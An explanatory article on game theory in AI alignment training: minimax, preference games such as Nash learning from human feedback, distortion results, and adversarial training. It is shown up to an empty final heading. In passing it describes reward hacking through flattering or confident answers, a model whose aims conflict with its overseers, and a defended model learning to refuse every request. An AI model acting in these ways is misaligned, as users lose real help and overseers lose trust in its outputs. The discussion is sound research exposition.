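# When zero-sum framings help and when they distort alignment training

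## What makes a situation zero-sum?

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a zero-sum game is one in which every gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. The idea is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because researchers have built many training and testing methods as contests. In some, a rater chooses between two answers. In others, one model searches for prompts that make another misbehave, or two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Safety teams also design their monitoring as if the monitored model were trying to evade it.

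Some of these contests reflect real conflicts of interest. In others, the designers added the conflict because the mathematics of contests is convenient, and the method can then reward behaviour that none of them wanted. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary, mostly from game theory but also from machine learning.

### Players and payoffs

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. In training, the payoff is usually the reward, which is the score that the training procedure adjusts the model to increase. If a strategy involves chance, such as choosing heads half the time, the payoff is an average over the possible outcomes.

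In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. If they add up to some other fixed number, as when two models split one point between them, the game is constant-sum. Subtracting half a point from each player makes that game zero-sum without changing which strategy is better for anyone. The opposite extreme is a common-interest game, in which all players receive the same payoff. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) gives the example of two people starting a joint venture. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not be opposed, so both players may gain or both may lose. Most real situations, including most conflicts, are general-sum. *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto* retells the economist Thomas Schelling's story of a prominent political theorist who had not understood that a conflict could be anything but zero-sum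 until he read Schelling's book.

In everyday speech, "zero-sum" describes contests over resources, such as theft, elections, or a fixed budget. Demski (2020), in *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, argues that this differs from the game-theoretic idea. Payoffs in game theory measure how much the players care about outcomes, and the same sum of money can matter far more to one player than to another. Only one candidate can win a seat in parliament, but if both prefer a peaceful election to a violent one, the election is general-sum. *Positive sum doesn't mean "win-win"* (2026) notes that a positive-sum exchange can still have a loser, as when one side gains 5 dollars and the other loses 2.

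A better test is to look for two outcomes that both players rank in the same order. If such a pair exists, the game is not zero-sum, however hostile the players are. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that when no such pair exists, even if the players can randomise, the payoffs can always be rescaled and shifted to sum to zero.

### What the minimax theorem gives

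Suppose a player knows nothing about the opponent and wants to be safe. For each strategy she can work out the worst payoff that the opponent could inflict on her, and then choose the strategy whose worst case is best. The payoff she secures this way is her security level: the amount she can guarantee whatever the other player does or wants. (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Maxmin Strategies*, call it the safety level.)

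In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If player 1 must commit to a side and player 2 finds out which, player 1 loses, so she can guarantee herself only −1. If player 2 must commit instead, player 1 wins and gets +1. Moving first is therefore a serious handicap, unless the players may randomise. A player who chooses by tossing the coin can announce this plan in advance without helping the opponent. Player 1 can then guarantee herself an average of 0, and player 2 can prevent her from averaging more.

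John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap always closes like this when two players have finitely many options, may randomise, and have exactly opposed payoffs. Write u(x, y) for player 1's payoff when she plays x and player 2 plays y. Then

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y).$$

The left side is what player 1 can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff player 2 can hold her to. The two sides are equal, and this number is the value of the game. *Value and Equilibrium* (Sorin, 2022) restates the theorem in a form useful for thinking about safety. If player 1 has a reply to each opposing strategy that earns at least *a*, then she has a single strategy that earns at least *a* against all of them, so she does not need to know which opponent she will face.

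The standard solution concept for games in general is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing their own alone. In two-player zero-sum games, each player's equilibrium payoff equals their security level, the most they can guarantee whatever the opponent does. This is not obvious, because equilibrium concerns mutual stability while the security level is a one-sided guarantee. *Lecture 12* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) gives a short proof. If (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium, player 2 cannot gain by leaving y\*. Since player 2's gains are player 1's losses, x\* guarantees player 1 at least u(x\*, y\*). No other strategy guarantees more, because player 2 could answer it with y\*, and x\* is already a best reply to y\*.

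In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, so the game has a single value regardless of which equilibrium is played. The equilibria are also interchangeable. If each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium, so the players don't need to coordinate. Each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees them at least their equilibrium payoff, on average, against any opponent, including an irrational one.

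Two-player zero-sum games are also easier to solve. Linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation technique, finds their equilibria, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general even with two players, as Cai, Candogan and colleagues point out in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*. Simple learning rules also lead to optimal strategies. If both players repeat the game and adjust so that in hindsight no fixed strategy would have done noticeably better, their average play approaches optimal strategies. This is a large part of the appeal of training a model against an opponent that learns alongside it.

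However, the guarantee covers only opponents who are limited to the strategies the designer wrote down and scored by the payoffs the designer chose. It does not cover an attack that nobody included in the strategy set. Knowing that a minimax value exists also doesn't provide a way to achieve it. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) mentions chess as a zero-sum game too large for the minimax value to be of practical use, and the space of things a language model might write is much larger than chess.

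### What fails when interests are not opposed

Two colleagues must each choose file format A or B. If both choose A, the first gets a payoff of 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. "Both A" and "both B" are equilibria, but they give each colleague different payoffs, so the game has no single value. The equilibria are also not interchangeable, because if one colleague follows the first and the other follows the second, their files are incompatible and both get 0. For the same reason, playing an equilibrium choice such as A no longer guarantees the equilibrium payoff. The first colleague can guarantee herself an average of 2/3 by choosing A with probability 1/3, but that is less than she would get from either agreement.

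Security levels still exist in general-sum games, and a player who has good reason to fear the other may still want to play for one. But the player can no longer be sure that playing safe won't lower their payoff, and it can lower it a good deal against a partner who would have cooperated.

Even a unique equilibrium may be a poor guide to how to play. Sorin discusses a game due to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler in which the players' interests are very nearly opposed. Player 1 picks top or bottom and player 2 picks left or right. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are (2, 0) for top-left, (1, 0) for bottom-right, and (0, 1) for the other two combinations. In the only equilibrium, player 1 plays top half the time and expects 2/3, but her expected payoff drops to 1/2 if player 2 always plays right. If she instead plays top one time in three, she guarantees herself an expected 2/3 whatever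 player 2 does. Sorin therefore sees no strong argument for sticking to the equilibrium if the game is played once.

Adding a third player causes similar problems, even if all the payoffs still add up to zero. Cai and colleagues build a small three-player game out of linked rounds of matching pennies. One equilibrium gives the players payoffs of −1, 0 and 1, another gives all of them 0, and the third player does not use the strategy with the best guarantee in any equilibrium. Requiring a three-player game to be zero-sum hardly restricts it, because, as Demski observes, any two-player game can be embedded in a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player whose payoff brings the total to zero. The theorem's benefits hold for two players with opposed payoffs, and a contest between two models that also affects a user is not obviously such a case.

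### Measuring the conflict in a game

Most games mix shared and opposed interests, so it helps to have a way to separate them. Kalai and Kalai give a very simple one. Let A be the first player's payoffs and B the second's. Then

$$(A,B)=\left(\frac{A+B}{2},\,\frac{A+B}{2}\right)+\left(\frac{A-B}{2},\,\frac{B-A}{2}\right).$$

The first part is a common-interest game in which both players receive the average of their payoffs. The second is a zero-sum game in which each player receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's. The two add up to the original game, and no other pair of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game does.

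The prisoner's dilemma is a natural test case. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Row player | Column player | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
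| Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the zero-sum part, the row player gets 2.5 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. In the common-interest part, cooperating is better by 0.5 if the other player cooperates and by 1.5 if the other defects. Adding the two parts gives defection the same net advantage as in the original game, which is 2 if the other player cooperates (5 against 3) and 1 if the other defects (1 against 0). The dilemma is that the competitive incentive outweighs the shared one in both cases, although both players would be better off if it did not.

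Now suppose a designer trains two agents in this game and rewards each for its lead over the other, so that only the last column counts. Each agent is still just as tempted to defect, but it no longer has a reason to resist. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish a good joint outcome from a bad one. Much of the worry about zero-sum framings is about this replacement of each agent's own payoff with its lead over the other.

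Kalai and Kalai use the common-interest and zero-sum parts of a game to choose a joint plan and divide its proceeds. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and split the customers if they choose the same place. One vendor earns 3 dollars per customer and the other earns 1 dollar. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make 300 and 100 dollars. The common-interest part gives the best joint plan, in which the more profitable vendor goes to the beach and the other to the airport, for a total of 680 dollars. The zero-sum part determines how they divide it. Its minimax value is 100 dollars to the more profitable vendor, so the final shares are half the total plus or minus that value, or 340 + 100 = 440 and 340 − 100 = 240 dollars. The more profitable vendor pays the other 160 dollars to stay at the airport. Kalai and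 Kalai note that this requires a binding agreement and the ability to make payments.

The split also requires the two players' payoffs to share a unit. Dollar payoffs do, but most preferences don't, and then the split can mislead badly. Demski rescales matching pennies so that one player gets 100 for a match while the other still gets 1 for a mismatch. This shouldn't change anyone's choices, and the players' interests are as opposed as before. But half the sum of the payoffs is now 50 for a match and 0.5 for a mismatch, so the formula gives a large common interest in matching that does not exist. Two copies of a model scored by the same judge have comparable payoffs because the designer made them so. For a person and a model, someone has to decide how to convert one's payoffs into the other's units.

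*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan et al., 2010) raises a different objection, that the split can change even when every incentive stays the same. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma receives an extra 5 whenever the other defects. Neither player controls their own bonus, so defecting is still better by 2 if the other cooperates and by 1 if the other defects. But the payoffs are now 3 each for mutual cooperation, 5 each if one player defects, and 6 each for mutual defection. Because the two players always receive the same payoff, the zero-sum part is zero and the game is one of pure common interest. The same incentives still lead both players to defect, but mutual defection is now the best outcome for both, whereas before it left both worse off than mutual cooperation.

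Candogan and colleagues prefer a decomposition that sets such effects aside as "nonstrategic", because they do not affect which outcomes are equilibria. They add that these effects can determine whether the equilibria are good for the players. In training, incentives determine what behaviour the process will produce, but whether that behaviour is desirable depends on the full payoffs, including how each player's choices affect others who cannot influence them. The Kalai and Kalai split is a reasonable summary of conflict over outcomes, but it should not be read as a prediction of play.

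### Where the payoffs come from in training

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further on feedback. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible output for each input. In a common version of this training, the policy generates two answers to a prompt, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, picks the better one. Judging every answer would be slow and expensive, so developers use a sample of verdicts to fit a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. A wider gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. It typically increases the average score minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a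 reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was fitted to. With enough optimization, the policy will produce answers that score well for bad reasons, perhaps because they are long, confident or flattering. Raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors, without doing the intended task better, is called reward hacking.

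This basic recipe trains one policy to raise one score, so it involves no contest between players. A contest arises when developers make the reward depend on a second model, and game theory then applies to whatever payoffs they have written. Those payoffs are a judge's verdicts, or predictions of them, so they reflect the benefit to the person who eventually uses the answer only as far as the judge has noticed it.

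### Three uses of "adversarial"

Alignment researchers use the word "adversarial" for at least three different relationships, and an argument that holds for one can be wrong for another.

Sometimes the adversaries are copies of the same model. In a preference game, for instance, two policies compete to produce the answer that people prefer, and each receives its probability of winning as its payoff. The two probabilities add up to one, so the game is constant-sum, but this opposition comes from the scoring. The copies came from the same training, the developers may deploy either of them, and people outside the contest care about the quality of the answers rather than which copy wins.

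In other cases the adversary is a helper model that developers build to test the main one. They reward the helper for finding inputs on which the main model fails, then use those failures to fix the main model. The two models' rewards may be exact opposites, but the developers use both models to make the main one harder to break. It is an empirical question whether exactly opposed rewards are the best way to get useful tests from the helper, and how the main model learns to win. For example, it might learn to decline every request, which would make it very hard to provoke into a harmful answer.

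The word has its most literal sense when the adversaries are people and the model itself. No designer has chosen opposed payoffs here, but training may have left the model with aims that conflict with those of its overseers, and it may act on them. This conflict is a hypothesis, and the overseers cannot check it by observing the model's payoffs directly. The case for using the security level is strongest here, because its guarantee holds whatever the other player's aims are, and the overseers do not know the model's aims. The file-format example is still a reason for caution, because if the model's aims turn out to be mostly shared, precautions designed for an enemy can lose some of the benefits of cooperation. Work on assistance games instead assumes shared aims, and models people and AI as a team with one common payoff that only the person knows.

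The first question about any of these methods is who the players are, which is not always who the diagram shows. The second is whose payoffs are opposed, and whether the designers made them so or found them that way. The third is who is affected by the result without being a player. In a contest between an attacking model and a defending one, for example, someone with an ordinary medical question may be refused because the request looks a little like an attack.

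## Why does preference training pit two copies of a model against each other?

Researchers call the reward-model method described above reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model gives every answer a single number, so it can represent people's preferences only if those preferences rank the answers from worst to best. A group's combined preferences do not always do so, and preference games are largely a response to this problem.

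### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose three annotators rank three answers to the same prompt. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In a vote between A and B, A wins by 2 to 1, because the first and third annotators prefer it. B beats C by 2 to 1, and C beats A by 2 to 1. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, and no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. A reward model fitted to these votes would score all three answers equally, so it would give each answer a 50% chance of winning votes that split 2 to 1.

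*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, scores that agree with the majority on every pair of answers exist exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. It also estimates that, with three answers, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. If at least three annotators each rank the answers at random, the probability that there is no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows. This remains true if some answers are likelier than others to rank highly, as long as their advantage stays within fixed limits.

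These results concern random rankings, and real annotators' preferences may be much more orderly, especially on questions of fact. A cycle among poor answers also matters little. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them.

### A game with an imaginary opponent

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers, y and y′, and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The probability that a policy π beats a policy π′ is then an average over prompts x and over the answers that the two policies give:

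$$P(\pi \succ \pi') \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\;P(y \succ y' \mid x).$$

The first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π′) and the second player's is 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The payoffs add up to one by construction, even if everyone has the same tastes and both answers are excellent.

The method looks for the policy with the highest win probability against its worst opponent:

$$\pi^* \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

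Since the game is symmetric, its value is one half, and π\* wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the example with three annotators, π\* gives A, B and C with equal probability. Against this mixture, A ties with itself, beats B two thirds of the time and beats C one third of the time, so it wins half the time on average. The same is true of B and C, so no opponent can do better than one half. A policy that always gave the same answer would lose two thirds of the time to the right opponent.

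In practice, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, with strength τ and reference model μ:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') \;=\; P(\pi \succ \pi') \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) \;+\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

The opponent's penalty enters with a plus sign, which keeps the game constant-sum. This version provably has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty serves the same purpose as in RLHF, because a preference model, like a reward model, has errors that can be exploited.

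Both players are policies, and annotators' preferences determine their payoffs. The people who eventually read the answers don't take part in the game. The opponent is a mathematical device for checking whether another policy would do better. Because the game is symmetric, the same policy is an equilibrium strategy for both players, so developers need to train and deploy only one.

Voting theorists had studied this solution long before. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that without the KL penalty the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that picks the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average. RLHF also corresponds to a voting rule. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, its reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability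 that people prefer an answer to one drawn at random from the pool used for comparisons. In this sense RLHF's opponent is a fixed pool of answers, while the Nash method's opponent can be any policy.

The difference appears if the pool in the three-annotator example contains a second copy of B. A beats both copies, so its Borda score rises from 50% to about 54%, while C's falls to 46%. RLHF without a KL penalty would now always give A, although nobody's preferences have changed. The equilibrium still gives A and C one third of the time each, and the two copies of B share the remaining third. Halpern and colleagues note that the equilibrium is protected only against exact copies. An answer that people find even the slightest bit better or worse than B can shift it.

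The policy RLHF produces can also change abruptly when the population changes slightly. Munos and colleagues imagine three answers and three types of people. Each type prefers one answer to another and has no other preferences, and together the three preferences form a cycle. If the first type makes up 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the first answer. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, it always gives the second. With the original shares, the Nash policy gives the three answers 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3% of the time, and these percentages change smoothly as the shares change.

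However, Liu and colleagues proved that, without a KL penalty or ties, the Nash policy mixes answers when no single answer beats all the others, and otherwise gives only the winning answer. Under their random-ranking models, such a winner becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of answers. These models may overstate the variety to expect on ordinary prompts, where one answer is often better than the rest.

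### Why self-play can go round in circles

The obvious way to find the equilibrium is self-play, in which a policy trains against its current version. In the three-annotator example, suppose the policy mostly gives A. C does best against it, so training makes C more likely. Once C is common, B does best, and once B is common, A does. The average of all the policies from training can approach the equilibrium while the latest policy keeps circling it. Deploying the average would mean storing and running many versions of a large model, so researchers want the latest policy to converge.

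Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference model. They tested it on text summarisation, with a larger language model as the judge. With a weight of one eighth on the reference model, the resulting policy beat one trained by plain self-play in 59% of comparisons and an RLHF policy in 60%. A policy trained only against the fixed starting model did much worse, winning 21% of comparisons against the self-play policy and 15% against the RLHF policy. The choice of opponent therefore matters a good deal, even though nobody deploys the opponent. Munos and colleagues do not treat the result as proof that their approach is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned models of people's preferences.

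Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use a method that looks one step ahead. Let θ be the list of numbers that determine how likely each answer is, let Pπ be the list of each answer's win probabilities against π, and let η be the step size. Each round makes a trial update against the current policy, then goes back and makes the real update against the trial policy:

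$$\theta_{t+1/2} = (1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t + \eta\tau\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta\,P\pi_t,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t + \eta\tau\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta\,P\pi_{t+1/2}.$$

If the current policy gives A too often, the trial update moves towards C. The real update accounts for C soon being more common, so it moves less far towards C, which damps the circling. With exact updates and a small enough step, the bound on the policy's KL distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a fixed fraction, ητ, each round. With noisy updates, the policy approaches the equilibrium at the same rate but only gets near it.

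Zhou and colleagues also trained a small language model on safety-related prompts. Their method's two best versions beat the reference model in 77% of comparisons, against at most 73% for five other game-based methods. Another small model judged the comparisons, and they treated its verdicts as the true preferences. One of the other methods, MPO, did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model but won 51% to 54% of direct comparisons with it. Zhou and colleagues describe this as non-transitive, but it is not a cycle, because both methods beat the reference model.

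The exact method requires sampling uniformly from all possible answers, which Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, consider impractical for language models. Zhou and colleagues' experiment approximated this by making the model's sampling much more random than usual, so it doesn't exactly match the theory. Tiapkin and colleagues instead analysed plain self-play and proved that it converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. With a weaker penalty, it may be unstable. They add a second anchor that also keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself, so their proof no longer needs the strong penalty.

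### What winning guarantees to users

A policy that wins at least half its contests is not necessarily one that serves people well. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied the connection between the two. They suppose that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and that a user with utilities u prefers x to y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

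The number β measures how sharply users' choices follow their utilities. If β is close to zero, users choose almost at random. At β = 5, a user picks the better answer 62% of the time if its utility is higher by 0.1, and 99% if it is higher by 1. At β = 100, the user almost always picks the better answer in both cases.

The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility of users to the average utility that the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 3 means that for some population the best policy would deliver three times as much. Gölz and colleagues treat direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, as equivalent to RLHF. They proved the following bounds, where o(1) is a quantity that vanishes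 as β grows.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash method | (1/2 + o(1))β | (1/2 + o(1))β |
| RLHF and DPO | at least (1 − o(1))β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially in β, or without bound |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least (1/2 + o(1))β | at least (1/2 + o(1))β |

The proof for the Nash method is short and shows what the imaginary opponent contributes. Let π\* now stand for the permitted policy with the highest average utility, which nobody can identify from comparisons alone. The equilibrium policy does not lose on average to any permitted policy, so it does not lose to π\*. Gölz and colleagues then show that a policy with much lower average utility than its opponent would have to lose. Writing U for average utility, they prove that the win probability of π over π′ satisfies

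$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi')\right), \qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}.$$

If π is the Nash policy and π′ is π\*, the left side is at least zero, so U(π\*) is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's average utility. That factor is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 50 at β = 100. The adversarial framing helps here because the unknown best policy is one of the opponents the trained policy must withstand.

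Some loss is unavoidable for any method that uses one comparison per user. Suppose that β = 5 and that one answer has utility 1 for 20% of users and 0 for the rest, while many other answers have utility 0 for that 20% and 0.1 for everyone else. The minority almost always picks its favourite and the majority usually picks one of the others, so all comparisons come out close to even. No method can tell the minority's favourite from the other answers by its win rate, although its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

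RLHF can do far worse if the comparison data differ from what the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three answers, a, b and c. Most users like c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority strongly prefers b. The comparison data contain mostly c, so the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how each fares against c. The minority reliably chooses b over c, while the majority usually chooses c over a, so b can score higher than a. This wouldn't matter if the policy could give c, but the reference model almost never does, and the KL limit keeps the trained policy from doing so much more often. The policy therefore gives b, although the average utility of a is exponentially higher. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparison data come from the reference model. Its distortion can be unbounded if the two answers in each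 pair come from a joint distribution rather than from independent draws.

These are worst-case results and do not predict how the methods compare on ordinary data. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls the Nash method "intrinsically more pessimistic" than reward-based training, because it plans for an adversarial opponent, and questions whether this suits fine-tuning. A deployed assistant does not face a rival that picks answers to beat its own, so the pessimism cannot be justified as a defence against one. The distortion theorem instead justifies it as protection for users when we don't know which policy is best for them. How much that protection matters depends on how far a particular population is from the worst case.

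### When a narrow win hides a large loss

The bound of β/2 is weak when users almost always choose the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. For example, suppose 51% of users get 0.1 more utility from answer A than from answer B, and 49% get 1 more from B than from A. If each user's less preferred answer has a utility of 0, the average utility is 0.051 for A and 0.49 for B.

At β = 5, the majority often picks B by chance because it hardly cares, while the minority almost never picks A. A wins only about 32% of comparisons, so the Nash method correctly picks B. At β = 100, nearly everyone picks the answer they prefer, and A wins about 51%. The method then always picks A, even though A's average utility is less than a ninth of B's. The switch happens at about β = 39. RLHF makes the same choices here, because with only two answers both methods pick the one that wins most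 comparisons.

Accurate choices therefore made the data less informative, because the random errors at β = 5 were the only sign of how weakly the majority preferred A. More comparisons of the same kind would not help because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, two populations can produce identical win rates yet differ in which answer has the higher average utility. The same researchers describe richer kinds of data that could help in principle, such as two comparisons from each annotator, a choice of the best of three answers, or the time an annotator takes to decide. Many developers instead keep only the majority's verdict on each pair, so a 51 to 49 vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

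### Majorities, minorities and groups

In the example above, users' interests really are opposed as long as everyone must receive the same answer. The game represents this conflict only as a win probability, and the majority then gets its preferred answer every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that without a KL penalty, both RLHF and the Nash method always give the majority's answer, however small its lead.

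Even when the Nash policy mixes answers, its probabilities need not match the share of users who rank each answer first. Suppose 40% of users rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The equilibrium gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. C appears more often than B, although fewer users rank it first, because the probabilities depend on how the answers fare against one another.

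Kim and colleagues want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. These shares generally can't be worked out from pairwise data, but the data do set upper limits on them. If an answer wins only 40% of the votes against some rival, at most 40% of people can rank it first. Kim and colleagues take each answer's lowest vote share against any rival and make its probability proportional to that number. In the example with three rankings, the lowest vote shares are 40%, 35% and 25%, which exactly match the shares of people who rank each answer first, but in general the method only approximates them.

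They tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. Films chosen by RLHF and the Nash method beat a randomly chosen film in 78% and 77% of comparisons, compared with 60% for the fully proportional method. To measure proportionality, they divided how often a policy chooses each film by the share of people who rank it first, and took the lowest ratio. This was 0.49 for the proportional method and 0 for both RLHF and the Nash method, which means that under each of those two, at least one group never saw its favourite. The Nash method was harder to manipulate than RLHF. By misreporting its preferences, a group could raise its favourite's probability by an average of 0.012 under the Nash method and 0.061 under RLHF.

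The drawbacks and gains were both smaller on a language model. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on data in which simulated users disagreed about the expertise or style of answers. Its win rates were within one percentage point of DPO's. Proportionality rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for style but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for expertise. Estimating proportionality required another model to classify the answers, which added noise.

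Kim and colleagues also proved that no method can both guarantee minorities a share and always choose an answer that beats every other. Which guarantee is better depends on the question. A policy that sometimes gives the minority's answer seems fair on a matter of taste. But if 10% of annotators prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a proportional policy would give that answer 10% of the time.

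Serving different answers to different people avoids some of this conflict. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups that want different answers and get no utility from each other's. Any single policy achieves an average utility of 1/2, but a policy that can use the user's group can achieve 1. The Nash method's guarantee covers the average over the whole population, so a group within it may fare much worse. Brodkey and colleagues' method learns a policy that uses a user's group memberships, and with enough data it gives each group on a list the same distortion bound that the Nash method gives the population. The groups may overlap, which rules out training a separate policy for each.

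In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under the Nash method and 1.08 under the new one, meaning that the best single choice for that group would have been 28% better than what it received under the Nash method and 8% better under the new one. The new method requires a list of groups in advance and each user's group memberships, so it offers no special protection to a minority missing from the list. If group membership doesn't help predict preferences, the worst-case bound cannot improve. Halpern and colleagues add that adapting answers to each user may narrow the information people receive and reinforce their existing views.

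An average win rate can also hide failures on particular prompts. One policy might win 60% of the time on every prompt, while another wins 70% of the time on five-sixths of prompts and 10% on the rest. Both average 60%, so an ordinary preference game treats them as equally good. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure, which gives more weight to bad outcomes.

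With this change, the game is generally no longer constant-sum, because two cautious players would both prefer a certain tie to a coin flip for the win. Horwitz and colleagues nevertheless proved that, for a broad class of risk measures and with a KL penalty, the game has a single equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, so developers still need to train only one policy. In their experiments, the cautious policies did better on safety across different opponents and on types of harm held out from training, with no statistically significant loss in how often people's preferences favoured them.

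## Does training against a worst-case adversary make models robust?

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs that an opponent has chosen to make it fail, whereas the opponent in a preference game is another policy. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice.

### A game over the inputs

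Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formulation. Let θ be the model's parameters, x an input with correct label y, and S the set of changes the adversary may make. The loss L is a number that rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Training then tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

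The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the adversary change each pixel's colour values by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the full range.

In each training iteration, the attack starts from a random point near the image and takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The training algorithm then adjusts the model to lower the loss on the altered image.

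The adversary's payoff is the loss and the model's payoff is minus the loss, so the game is zero-sum by construction. The adversary has no interests of its own and represents the designer's uncertainty about which inputs will arrive, some of which may come from real attackers. The method offers a security level: if the loss is small under the worst permitted change, no permitted change will fool the model, regardless of who makes it or why.

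This guarantee depends on finding the worst change, and gradient methods can miss it. Mądry and colleagues ran their attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses were very similar, so they conjectured that other attacks using the same gradient information would not do much better. Their best CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 46% of attacked images (its robust accuracy).

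The game also lacks some of the guarantees of the minimax theorem, which lets both players randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist if both the classifier and the adversary can randomise, but developers normally deploy a single fixed classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) shows that alternating between attack and defence can fail to converge to an equilibrium, even in a simple linear version of the game.

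### Why the adversary should not maximise the loss

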